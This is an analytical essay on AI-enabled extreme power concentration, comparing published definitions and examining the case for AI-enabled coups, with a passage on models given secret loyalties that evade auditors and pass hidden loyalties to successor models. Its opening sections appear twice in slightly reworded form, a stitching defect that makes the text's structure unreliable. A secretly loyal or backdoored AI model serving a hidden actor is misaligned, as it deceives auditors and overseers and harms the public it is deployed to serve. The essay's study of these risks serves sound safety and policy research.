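# AI-enabled extreme power concentration: whether researchers agree on how to think about it, and why its study is so new

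## What extreme power concentration is and what agreement about it would mean

Extreme power concentration is the possibility that advanced AI lets a small group gain lasting, unchecked control over everyone else. It is closely related to a better-known risk, AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain control against human wishes. The main introduction to the subject is 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a long article by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought for readers choosing careers based on the problems they could help solve. Hadshar announced the article in a December 2025 forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, and warned readers not to take it as an authoritative view. She wrote that people had not been thinking seriously about the risk for very long and that "there isn't yet a consensus way of thinking about it".

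That remark is hard to check because a "way of thinking" could mean a definition, a theory of causes, a moral view or a plan. Telling these apart requires an understanding of the risk.

Power is already very unequal. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to the 80,000 Hours profile, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But nobody today is close to deciding everything. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the world GDP of $110 trillion. Even that overstates Walmart's share, since its revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Extreme power concentration would go far beyond today's inequality, with a few people making all the important decisions about the future.

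### The basic mechanism

Anyone who wants to carry out a very large project today needs many other people to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever is in charge has to recruit these people, pay them and persuade them that the project is at least acceptable, and any of them can quit or refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in the same month as the forum post, Hadshar said that a coup, an invasion and a company like Amazon all depend on lots of people being willing to cooperate, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". That limit goes away if AI systems can do the work.

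The two headcounts are only a rough guide to how strong the limit is. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so the project needed their labour much more than their approval. A coup fits the argument better, because soldiers ordered to move against their own government usually understand what they are being asked to do.

An AI workforce is a large number of AI systems doing jobs that employees would otherwise do. Hadshar suggests picturing some companies growing to ten or a hundred times their size while others stay as they are. Money already buys labour, but slowly and with difficulty, because people have particular skills and turn some work down, organisations stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size, and new people take a long time to raise. The owner of an AI system can run more copies of it, up to the limit of the available compute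 (the computing hardware that AI runs on). So people would be able to turn wealth into work much faster than they can now, and that work could earn them more wealth.

If the economy and the army can both run without human workers, ordinary people will also lose the power to hurt a government or an employer by striking. They have that power now because nearly everyone has labour to sell, and nobody else can easily take it from them.

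Hadshar acknowledges that none of this would concentrate power if AI helped everybody equally. The argument also needs the premise that access to the best systems will be very uneven. There are decent reasons to expect this, since rich people and firms can buy more compute, and developers already use some models that they have not released to the public. Inside an organisation, loyal AI systems could replace staff until a few people at the top command the whole workforce. But strong commercial competition could also keep giving ordinary customers better models, and this premise seems less secure to me than the one about labour.

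## What extreme power concentration is and what agreement about it would mean

Extreme power concentration is the possibility that advanced AI lets a small group gain lasting, unchecked control over everyone else. It is closely related to a better-known risk, AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain control against human wishes. The main introduction to the subject is 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a long article by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, written for readers who want to choose a career based on the problems they could help solve. Hadshar announced the article in a December 2025 forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, and warned readers not to take it as an authoritative view. She wrote that people had not been thinking seriously about the risk for very long and that "there isn't yet a consensus way of thinking about it".

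That remark is hard to check because a "way of thinking" could be a definition, a theory of causes, a moral view or a plan. Distinguishing these requires understanding the risk.

Power is already very unequal. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to the 80,000 Hours profile, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But nobody today is close to deciding everything. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of the world GDP of $110 trillion. Even that overstates Walmart's share of the economy, since its revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others, while GDP counts only the value that each firm adds. The word "extreme" distinguishes today's inequality from a world in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future.

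### The basic mechanism

Very large projects today need many people to carry them out. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever is in charge has to recruit these people, pay them and persuade them that the project is at least acceptable, and any of them can quit or refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in the same month as the forum post, Hadshar said that a coup, an invasion and a company like Amazon all depend on many people being willing to cooperate, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". That limit goes away if AI systems can do the work instead.

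The two headcounts are only a rough guide to how strong the limit is. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so the project needed their labour much more than their approval. A coup fits the argument better, because soldiers ordered to move against their own government usually understand what the order means.

An AI workforce is a large number of AI systems doing jobs that employees would otherwise do. Hadshar suggests picturing some companies growing to ten or a hundred times their size while others stay as they are. Money already buys labour, but slowly and with difficulty, because people have particular skills and turn some work down, organisations stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size, and new people take a long time to raise. The owner of an AI system can run more copies of it, up to the limit of the available compute (the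 computing hardware that AI runs on). Owners would therefore be able to turn wealth into work much faster than they can now, and that work could earn them more wealth.

Ordinary people would lose leverage at the same time. Most people have labour to sell, and nobody else can easily take it from them, which is why a strike can hurt a government or an employer. If the economy and the army can both run without human workers, strikes lose that power.

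None of this would concentrate power if AI helped everybody equally, as Hadshar acknowledges. The argument therefore depends on access to the best systems being very uneven. There are decent reasons to expect this. Rich people and firms can buy more compute, and developers already use some models that they have not released to the public. Inside an organisation, loyal AI systems could replace staff until a few people at the top command the whole workforce. But strong commercial competition could keep giving ordinary customers access to better models.

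The most dramatic reason to expect uneven access is an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research even better. If rivals start far enough behind, or the first jump is big enough, the leading developer might keep its advantage permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all power in the world. But the feedback might be weak, or fade early enough for rivals to catch up.

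Some power concentration scenarios depend more than others on a large intelligence explosion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar concedes that a company could secretly build a robot army and take over the world only after a very large one. But a head of state who gets military AI systems trained to be personally loyal needs no technical lead, and could buy the systems from several competing firms.

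### Entrenchment

Entrenchment, or lock-in, is the point at which nobody can contest or reverse a distribution of power. Past tyrannies have ended in several ways. Other states conquered Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries that ran things differently, and dictators die. Hadshar worries that AI could prevent each of these endings. A single world power would have no rivals to conquer or outcompete it, and AI systems running a government could preserve a leader's values after the leader's death. Even if several powers survived, they might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world's resources among them, though it is unclear whether the technology will ever allow this.

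*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adds the leader's inner circle to the list. Heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and company heads have relied on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could make these people unnecessary.

Writers differ on how long "lasting" has to be. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) as one possible moment of lock-in. It could lead to others, such as the creation of a permanent world government or the division of resources in space. Hadshar is generally sceptical of claims that something will last forever, and thinks extreme power concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted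 only ten or a hundred years.

### Three routes to political power

A big AI workforce does not automatically put its owner in charge of a country, so the argument needs some account of how one leads to the other. Hadshar describes three routes in the 80,000 Hours profile:

- In a power grab, people use AI to seize control of an existing institution, such as a government.
- Economic forces could make some actors so wealthy that they can easily influence existing institutions or bypass them.
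- Epistemic interference is the erosion, deliberate or not, of most people's ability to understand events and act together.

She is most worried about combinations of routes. For example, someone who has seized a government can more easily control what the public learns, and a confused public is less likely to stop the next seizure. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

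### What researchers disagree about

Hadshar's forum post briefly lists several disagreements, including whether human power concentration and AI takeover are distinct risks. Some researchers think they are. Others regard both as forms of power concentration, and Hadshar reports two of their objections to the distinction. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the two risks would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that even if it later became clear who had won, most of the value of the future would be lost either way.

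Hadshar has some sympathy with this. She said in the interview that she separates the two to simplify the analysis, and that researchers who work on gradual disempowerment had called the line arbitrary. (Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, with no seizure of power.) But she gave a reason for keeping some distinction in her working notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025). If AI systems took over, power might end up spread among a great many of them, so it would shift away from humans without becoming concentrated.

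Researchers also disagree about how small a ruling group must be for power to count as extremely concentrated. Some worry mostly about one person or a handful, while others worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. On this broader view, rule by several thousand owners and officials is already a disaster to prevent.

Researchers also differ on the role of intent. Some mostly fear people who set out to seize power, and others fear economic forces and incentives that empower the few without anyone aiming at it. Two examples Hadshar gave in a discussion under the working notes suggest that a deliberate process can be slower than an accidental one. A cabal of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to slide their country into dictatorship. Or competing firms might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has built defences against it, because they cannot agree to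 hold back, and the damage might take only months.

Those who mostly fear a deliberate seizure of power disagree about who would carry it out. Some picture the head of an AI company, and others a head of state.

These debates are unsettled and have no fixed sides. In the interview, Hadshar called the field "still fairly conceptually confused", and her own framing changed within a year. She first published the profile in April 2025, and an earlier version, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on a paper about coups that she had co-written. She broadened it partly because she had come to care more about routes other than coups, and partly because she thought that talk of coups was more likely to start a political fight.

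### Four levels of agreement

Researchers could agree about the definition of extreme power concentration, its causes, its harm or the response to it. Of the four disagreements Hadshar describes, two are about definition (whether AI rulers count, and how many rulers are too many) and two are about causes (whether anyone intends the outcome, and who that would be). Elsewhere in the post, she includes harm and response among the things she wishes people understood better.

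People can agree on one of these but not another because each calls for a different kind of judgement. A definition is partly a choice, which a researcher can make for convenience. Claims about causes are predictions. Judgements of harm depend on values, and the choice of response depends on what is feasible and how it would affect other risks.

Hadshar and her Forethought colleague Tom Davidson, for example, wrote the paper on coups with Lukas Finnveden, and both accept that power grabs, wealth and public understanding all matter. But they disagree about how central power grabs are. Hadshar said in her 80,000 Hours interview that she gives more weight than Davidson does to the economic and epistemic routes.

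People who agree about the causes of concentration can also disagree about its harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. Anyone who predicts either one also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. One commenter under Hadshar's post was optimistic even about a future in which humanity is as careless as possible, reasoning that people's selfish wants would be satisfied long before a galaxy's resources ran out, leaving altruism to decide what happens to the rest.

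People who share the concern can still disagree about how to respond. Another commenter agreed that the problem was important but objected that the list of remedies left out a ban on superintelligent AI until someone knows how to make it safe.

People can also back the same measure for different reasons. Public information about who is using which AI systems, and with how much compute, could help expose a plotting executive, and it could also reveal a slow drift of power towards a few firms. Hadshar favours measures of this kind while the causes remain uncertain. Other measures depend much more on getting the causes right. For example, auditing AI models for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group) would help prevent a coup, but Hadshar thinks it would do little about gradual disempowerment.

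The levels affect one another. If a definition allows AI systems to be the rulers, then AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend becomes one of the causes. If a definition requires entrenchment, a coup that the public could reverse a year later does not count. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, has suggested a frame that avoids some of these choices. As Hadshar reports it, the main danger is that AI undermines existing checks and balances. Hadshar lists formal checks such as law and elections, the spread of money and military force among many hands, and "soft" checks such as access to information. This frame describes a cause without first settling who ends up in power or whether they intended to.

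Shared terms would make it easier to tell real disagreements from differences in wording, and Stead and Hobbs say that one aim of their work is to give researchers and policymakers a shared language. In a small sign of uptake, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how readily AI models help users to gain power or take it from others, cites Stead and Hobbs for its definition of power. Predictions about causes also need evidence, and Martorell and colleagues describe the existing work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical.

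## How published definitions differ

The easiest way to check whether researchers agree is to compare their written definitions. Most definitions of extreme power concentration date from 2025 and 2026, and they were written for different purposes. 80,000 Hours was advising people on their careers, a grantmaker was telling applicants what it would fund, and people compiling a risk catalogue needed categories for other people's warnings.

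The closest wordings come from 80,000 Hours, from Stead and Hobbs, and from the grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar describes an outcome in which a small number of people have "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, describes a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Stead and Hobbs, also writing in 2026, give the most detailed definition. It has three parts:

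- AI enables one actor, or a small group of actors, to acquire power.
- The actors use that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

These three definitions differ on whether they cover a group that has overwhelming power but doesn't use it. Suppose the directors of an AI company could overrule any government on Earth but chose not to. They would fit Hadshar's description because they would have the power to make all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs write that power gained from AI causes harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others, so the directors would not yet fit their definition. One could object that people who have a say in important decisions only because the directors allow it have already lost most of what mattered.

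### What counts as power

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They take this from the sociologist Max Weber, whom they quote as defining power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Their "including" matters, because it also covers people who get their way when nobody objects. AI might produce a lot of power of this kind. A government whose citizens get all their news through a chatbot that it controls may never meet any resistance. (Weber's German actually reads "even against resistance", so Stead and Hobbs are closer to him than the translation they quote.)

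Some of the 2026 writing on the subject starts instead from a model by another sociologist, Michael Mann, who divided social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one kind into another, as when a rich donor buys influence over a party. But they can also hold one kind without another. A general can command an army without being rich, and a famous preacher may have no say over taxes.

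Mann's separation of military from political power is especially useful because heads of state have normally depended on soldiers for military power, and an automated army would put both kinds in the same hands. Economic power could also become more concentrated if AI does the work, because income would move from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. Mann's model helps identify where power might build up but sets no threshold for extreme concentration, so it complements the definitions.

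The other texts' lists of the kinds of power overlap heavily with Mann's. Stead and Hobbs name economic, political, military, and epistemic or ideological power, where "epistemic" refers to control over facts and knowledge. Longview Philanthropy lists seven things that AI might put under a few people's control, including a large share of knowledge work, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the information environment. Most of these fit easily under one of Mann's headings, but cutting-edge scientific research is harder to place because it could increase all four kinds of power. On the whole, the authors seem to agree about what power consists of, and to disagree about who has to hold it, how much of it, and for how long.

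Stead and Hobbs also explain how an actor could get ahead of everyone else. It might have better AI models, whether through a slowly growing lead, an intelligence explosion or a sudden theft. It might combine widely available AI with something that others lack, such as a government's security services. Or it might control the hardware. They report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute.

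Those figures measure how concentrated supply is, and concentrated supply falls short of concentrated power over people. The three cloud companies compete with one another, and all rely on chips that other companies manufacture.

### Who can hold it

Hadshar limits the profile to human rulers, partly because some of the dynamics are specific to them and partly because 80,000 Hours already has articles about AI systems gaining power. Longview Philanthropy also refers to a small group of people. Stead and Hobbs use the word "actor", with heads of state, companies and countries as examples, but do not specify whether an AI system could be one.

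*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), written by a fellow and two graduate students at Harvard, goes much further by treating some AI systems as holders of power in their own right. It calls AI a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, and maps how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) flow among the four.

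Under their test, an entity is an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It does not need to be conscious or to intend anything. The authors compare AI systems to companies, which courts came to treat as actors without believing that companies had minds. One of their examples is a bank that freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection algorithm flagged it. A market fails the test because it has no clear boundary and produces no decisions that anyone can trace back to it.

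This test seems too easy to pass. The bank chose the fraud-detection system and can replace it, so it is more natural to say that the bank has the power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train their staff to work with it, until removing it would be highly disruptive. That is plausible for some systems, but the degree of dependence varies. Because they want to rebalance power among all four actors, they do not need to decide how much power an AI system must hold for the outcome to be extreme.

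### How many rulers are too many

None of these authors gives a maximum number of rulers, which leaves open whether to worry only about a handful or also about thousands.

The choice of definition affects which causes deserve attention. As Hadshar points out in *New 80k problem profile*, it would be difficult for one person to end up in charge without seizing power, so anyone who mainly fears a lone dictator has good reason to focus on power grabs. Rule by several thousand owners and officials could come about without one, as wealth and influence accumulate in the same few places.

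The number of rulers is a poor measure of power concentration unless we also know what checks they face. The US Congress has 535 voting members, who make laws for over 300 million people. Hardly anyone would call this extreme power concentration, because voters can remove the members and courts can strike down the laws they pass. If the same 535 people had permanent seats and an automated army, the size of the group would not be reassuring. Size still matters somewhat, because a larger group is more likely to quarrel, leak its plans or block its own worst members.

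The definitions also differ in what they count. Stead and Hobbs count actors, and a country can be a single actor. One of their routes to economic disempowerment is for one country's economy to far outgrow the rest of the world's. If that country were a healthy democracy, hundreds of millions of citizens would share control of it. Hadshar's profile covers the same possibility, but she counts people. In her view, outgrowing the world would leave a handful of people in charge only if the country or company was already very centralised, or if somebody later seized control of it.

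### Where inequality comes in

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review in which Peter Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks described in earlier frameworks, has a much broader category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It includes the risk of a handful of powerful organisations monopolising the most valuable AI, and of governments using centralised AI for censorship, oppression and surveillance. But it also includes people losing access to welfare or insurance when AI is built into essential services, and workers accepting lower pay to compete with AI assistants. The reviewers give the example of AI companies that have exploited refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for online piecework.

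The same heading therefore covers both an underpaid data worker and a world dictatorship. That is reasonable in a catalogue, where every warning needs a category and many of the original authors discussed power and fairness together. But it makes it harder to tell how worried people are about the extreme outcome. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate this category in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and an expert could have rated it highly because of either concern.

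Longview Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, ask applicants to focus tightly on extreme power concentration rather than on "existing inequalities" or technology policy in general. Hadshar also sets today's inequality aside, while calling it a problem in its own right.

### The definitions side by side

| Text | Who holds power | How many | Over what | How lasting | Is intent needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
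| 80,000 Hours | Humans | A small number | All important decisions about the future | No minimum, though Hadshar expects it to be hard to reverse | No |
| Stead and Hobbs | Actors, such as leaders, companies or countries | One or a small group | A majority of people | Entrenched beyond contest or reversal | Partly: someone must use the power |
| Longview Philanthropy | People | A small group | The lives of everyone else | Durable, perhaps for many generations | Not specified |
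| *The AI risk repository* | Companies, governments and other groups | No fixed number | AI technology, resources and benefits | No minimum | No |
| Mann's model | Any person or organisation | Not specified | Ideological, economic, military and political life | Not specified | Not specified |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | People, states, enterprises and some AI systems | Not specified | Five kinds of power | Not specified | No |

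The column on intent needs some explanation. Hadshar includes economic forces that enrich a few people without anyone planning it. Stead and Hobbs allow for an accidental rise to power, such as a lead that grows gradually, but then describe actors who use the power they have gained. Most of the mechanisms that Longview Philanthropy describes involve deliberate action, such as keeping the best AI systems to oneself. But it also invites research on mass unemployment and on governments that come to depend on income from AI, both of which can happen without anyone intending to concentrate power.

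### Four invented cases

Applying the definitions to particular cases shows how much the differences in wording matter. Consider four:

- **The loyal army.** A head of state replaces the army of a mid-sized country with machines that obey only him. Other countries carry on as before.
- **The executives.** About 300 executives of AI companies decide policy for most of the world, while elections continue.
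- **The empty chair.** AI systems run governments, courts and companies, and no human is in charge of them.
- **The ten-year ruler.** One man uses an AI workforce to rule the whole world for ten years, until his own officials overthrow him.

Mann's model and *The Digital Gorilla* have no threshold to apply, so the table covers the other four texts.

| Case | 80,000 Hours | Stead and Hobbs | Longview Philanthropy | *The AI risk repository* |
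| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loyal army | No, but a possible step towards it | No, if "a majority" means a majority of the world | No, but within the work it wants to fund | Yes |
| The executives | Yes, if they make all the important decisions | Only if voters can no longer reverse it | Probably, if it lasts | Yes |
| The empty chair | No | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| The ten-year ruler | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |

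The loyal army is perhaps the most surprising case, since many people would think of it first. Hadshar says that seizing a government would not be enough, because even the most powerful government today does not make all the important decisions. She adds that a power grab in the United States or China could turn into world dominance if that country also led in AI.

Whether the head of state meets Stead and Hobbs's definition depends on whether "majority" means most of his own citizens or most of the world's people. He has disempowered most of his own citizens, but Stead and Hobbs introduce the risk as a global one. On the global reading, no ruler could qualify just by controlling his own population, because even India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people. Longview Philanthropy's phrase "everyone else" has the same effect, but the staff who wrote it have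 practical interests wider than their definition, since they also ask for projects on autonomous weapons and on AI models with a "singular" loyalty to one person or small group.

The case of the executives closely resembles a scenario Hadshar described in her 80,000 Hours interview. In it, political parties use biased AI systems, built by large technology companies, to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Hadshar also agreed that executives from several evenly matched companies could hold intolerably concentrated power.

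Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, the executives' power is not entrenched if a new party could win an election and break up the companies. That might be very hard to find out, because as long as nobody runs against the companies and wins, a country where this is possible looks much the same as one where it isn't.

If AI systems held power instead of humans, the word "actor" would be the main difficulty in applying the definitions. If Stead and Hobbs would accept an AI system as an actor, a single system in charge of everything would probably count as extreme power concentration. Thousands of separate systems with no common plan would not count, because they would not be a small group, even though humans would have lost just as much power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could easily describe this case as a shift of power towards the fourth actor. The dispute over whether to separate it from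 rule by humans is as much about causes as about terminology.

The definitions differ most clearly on the ruler who held power for ten years. Hadshar does not think extreme power concentration has to be permanent to be worth preventing, so the ruler can count as a case from his first day in charge. Stead and Hobbs's definition excludes him because his officials reversed the arrangement. Longview Philanthropy describes a regime that could last for many generations, which is much longer than a decade.

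Stead and Hobbs's definition would be hard to apply in the fifth year, before anyone knows the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki published in October 2026, warns that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that its loss is permanent. A claim of permanence needs a reason to think that recovery will stay out of reach.

So anyone living under the ruler could only predict whether the ruler's power would prove entrenched. Stead and Hobbs suggest signs to look for, including whether the ruler still depends on officials, whether people have labour to withhold, whether any rival could catch up, and whether society could function without the AI systems. In this case, an observer might have noticed that human officials could still act.

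### Why 80,000 Hours changed its title

The best-known definition has itself changed. The April 2025 version of the page, 80,000 Hours' "AI-enabled power grabs", was a warning that the people who build or control advanced AI might use it to take over whole economies, militaries and governments. It described three pathways:

- People at an AI company seize control, either through secretly loyal systems that others have deployed widely or by building something powerful enough in private.
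- A military leader or a foreign government gains the loyalty of military AI systems, which lack a human soldier's ability to mutiny.
- Political leaders, elected or not, use AI for surveillance and law enforcement to remove any challenger.

All three involve someone trying to gain or keep power. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours updated the page, renamed it "Extreme power concentration", and made power grabs only one of three routes to such concentration.

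This change reverses some of the verdicts above. Under the April wording, the head of state with the loyal army was a central example of the danger, but since December he has counted as at most a step toward it. If the 300 executives gained their influence simply because their companies became rich and indispensable, they fit the current page well but had no obvious place on the earlier one, which was about power grabs.

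Hadshar made the change because she had grown more concerned about routes other than coups and because she feared starting a political fight. She said the second reason was a significant part of the decision. She worried that people would come to see measures against power concentration as left-wing or right-wing and oppose them for that reason, which would make it hard to build a broad coalition.

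Only the first reason is about the risk itself, so the broader title is weaker evidence of a shift in Hadshar's view of the danger than it appears. The second reason is sensible because almost everybody could be an ally on this subject, but the calmer wording has a drawback. A soldier, a judge or an engineer can recognise a coup and refuse to take part because it is a specific event, but it is much harder to say who should refuse what when power is concentrating.

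### Whether the harm is part of the definition

A definition can also settle in advance something that looks like a finding. Sienicki and Sienicki object that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and this objection applies to some definitions more than others. Stead and Hobbs include severe disempowerment and entrenchment in theirs, so a mild or brief case would not count as extreme power concentration. The objection then becomes a question of how often AI that empowers a few people would lead to an outcome that meets this definition.

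Hadshar's definition leaves open whether extreme power concentration is harmful, since a few people could make all the important decisions and make them well. She accepts that a benevolent dictator is conceivable, so she has to argue separately that the outcome would be harmful. This makes her definition more useful for debating harm, because people who disagree about the harm can still agree on what they are discussing.

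Sienicki and Sienicki define their own outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to get it back. They separate two quantities. One is how much effective influence humans have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability, Q, that humans avoid losing their influence permanently, given some hazardous process, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q. Under the ten-year ruler, almost everyone's influence would be close to zero for a decade, but the loss would not be permanent.

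The scale leaves open how influence is distributed among people, which matters a great deal for this subject. Its authors acknowledge that anyone who wanted to measure human influence would have to specify this. Suppose one man controlled the whole world forever through AI systems that faithfully obeyed him. The value might stay near 1 if the scale measured whether any human is steering civilisation, but it would be near 0 if the scale measured how much say a typical person has.

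## The case that someone will seize power, and what past coups show

Deliberate seizure is the route to extreme power concentration with the most detailed argument behind it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of a state in which AI systems do the work that once needed many human supporters. The three researchers think a single person could carry one out, even in an established democracy.

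They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI systems in April 2025 fell well short of this. The researchers describe three ways AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers.

### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or a small group, whatever the law or the institution's rules require. A leader with such a workforce would not have to worry about staff refusing orders. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to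 accept a new prosecutor. With an obedient AI staff, nobody would have resigned, and the dismissal would have looked more routine.

AI that is loyal to a single leader could lead to a coup only if it is good enough to replace soldiers or officials, institutions deploy it widely, and the leader's orders outrank the law when the two conflict. The last condition is the most open to doubt. The Forethought researchers expect heavy scrutiny of government and military AI, and pressure to make it law-abiding. But they point out that even leaders with no thought of seizing power want staff who do as they are told. It is also hard to specify what a military system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of the researchers' scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow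 both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

That scenario is more believable than most because nobody has to plan it in advance. A head of state might discover only years later that the robots would obey an illegal order.

### Secret loyalty

No army would knowingly buy robots that obeyed the head of the company that made them, so a company head who wanted to control them would have to give them a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Through such a loyalty, someone with no place in the chain of command could gain control of a force that had passed all its vetting tests.

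Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that paper, describes two ways such loyalties vary. A loyalty might affect behaviour only after a narrow trigger, or the model might constantly assess whether the moment to act has come. The model might then take one preset action, or do whatever it judges most useful. Davidson and his colleagues worry about models that are flexible in both respects, like a human spy. Researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into models, but that is only weak evidence that anyone could build the flexible kind and keep it hidden.

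The plan works only if the company can hide the loyalty from auditors, few humans oversee the training, and the loyalty survives into the later systems that governments use. The Forethought researchers expect the automation of AI research to make all three conditions easier to meet. An executive whose AI staff did the research would not have to recruit any engineers, and each generation of secretly loyal systems could build the same loyalty into the next.

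It is much less clear whether auditors could detect the loyalty. The researchers accept that detection will also improve. Auditors could test a model's behaviour widely or study its internal activity, and the unusual training might leave traces in the data. Other AI models might notice the first attempt and oppose it. But the researchers argue that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access. Their case therefore depends heavily on one company being well ahead. If several companies had similar abilities and could inspect one another's models, a secret loyalty would be much riskier to attempt.

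### Exclusive access

Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would face no opponents with equally powerful AI and would not need human experts, who might quit or alert the authorities. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access could make a coup possible even if the army and the government had deployed little AI of their own.

This requires one project to get far ahead of the others and stay there, and a few people within it to keep the best systems to themselves. The Forethought researchers think both are plausible. The cost of developing the most advanced models was growing 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, which would push smaller developers out, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Inside a company, executives could demand unrestricted access for themselves while limiting everyone else's.

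Their footnotes contain some good evidence on the other side. The compute needed to reach any given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, so less wealthy groups could often match the leaders' results one or two years later. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since.

Whether a lag of a year or two matters depends on the speed of progress. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did before. A rival one year behind would then be too far behind to compete, though it would still be a serious check on the leader if progress continued at its usual pace.

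The three risk factors can also reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI engineers could insert secret loyalties into the next models, and a head of state with the best AI adviser could use it to help persuade the army to accept loyal systems.

### Coups as coordination problems

One premise of the argument is that coups depend on other people's cooperation, and historical research largely supports this. Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power* (2014), which also draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

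Suppose an officer would lose as much by backing a failed coup as by resisting a successful one. It is then in his interest to join if he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed, whatever he thinks of its aims. When he joins, its chances improve, which gives the next officer more reason to join. If officers believe a false announcement that the army has changed sides, they may therefore join and make it true.

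*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book, recounts its example of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers, and the plotters cancelled their attack on parliament because they were almost certain their troops would disobey.

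Automated troops loyal only to the plotters would have attacked. They would not need to guess which side was winning, so the plotters would have no coordination problem with them. Human soldiers would still be weighing their chances, and a core of completely reliable machines would make the plotters' claims more convincing to them.

This is why the Forethought researchers think a partly automated army could be enough. They cite coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. But the Gabon coup, which they date to 1963, took place in February 1964, and French troops restored the president within days. The other two show how few soldiers a coup needs in a country where people readily believe one will succeed. Soldiers in a mature democracy expect one another to stay loyal, so ten robots outside the president's office would probably not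 persuade many of them that a coup would succeed. The automated force would have to be strong enough to hold off the rest of the army.

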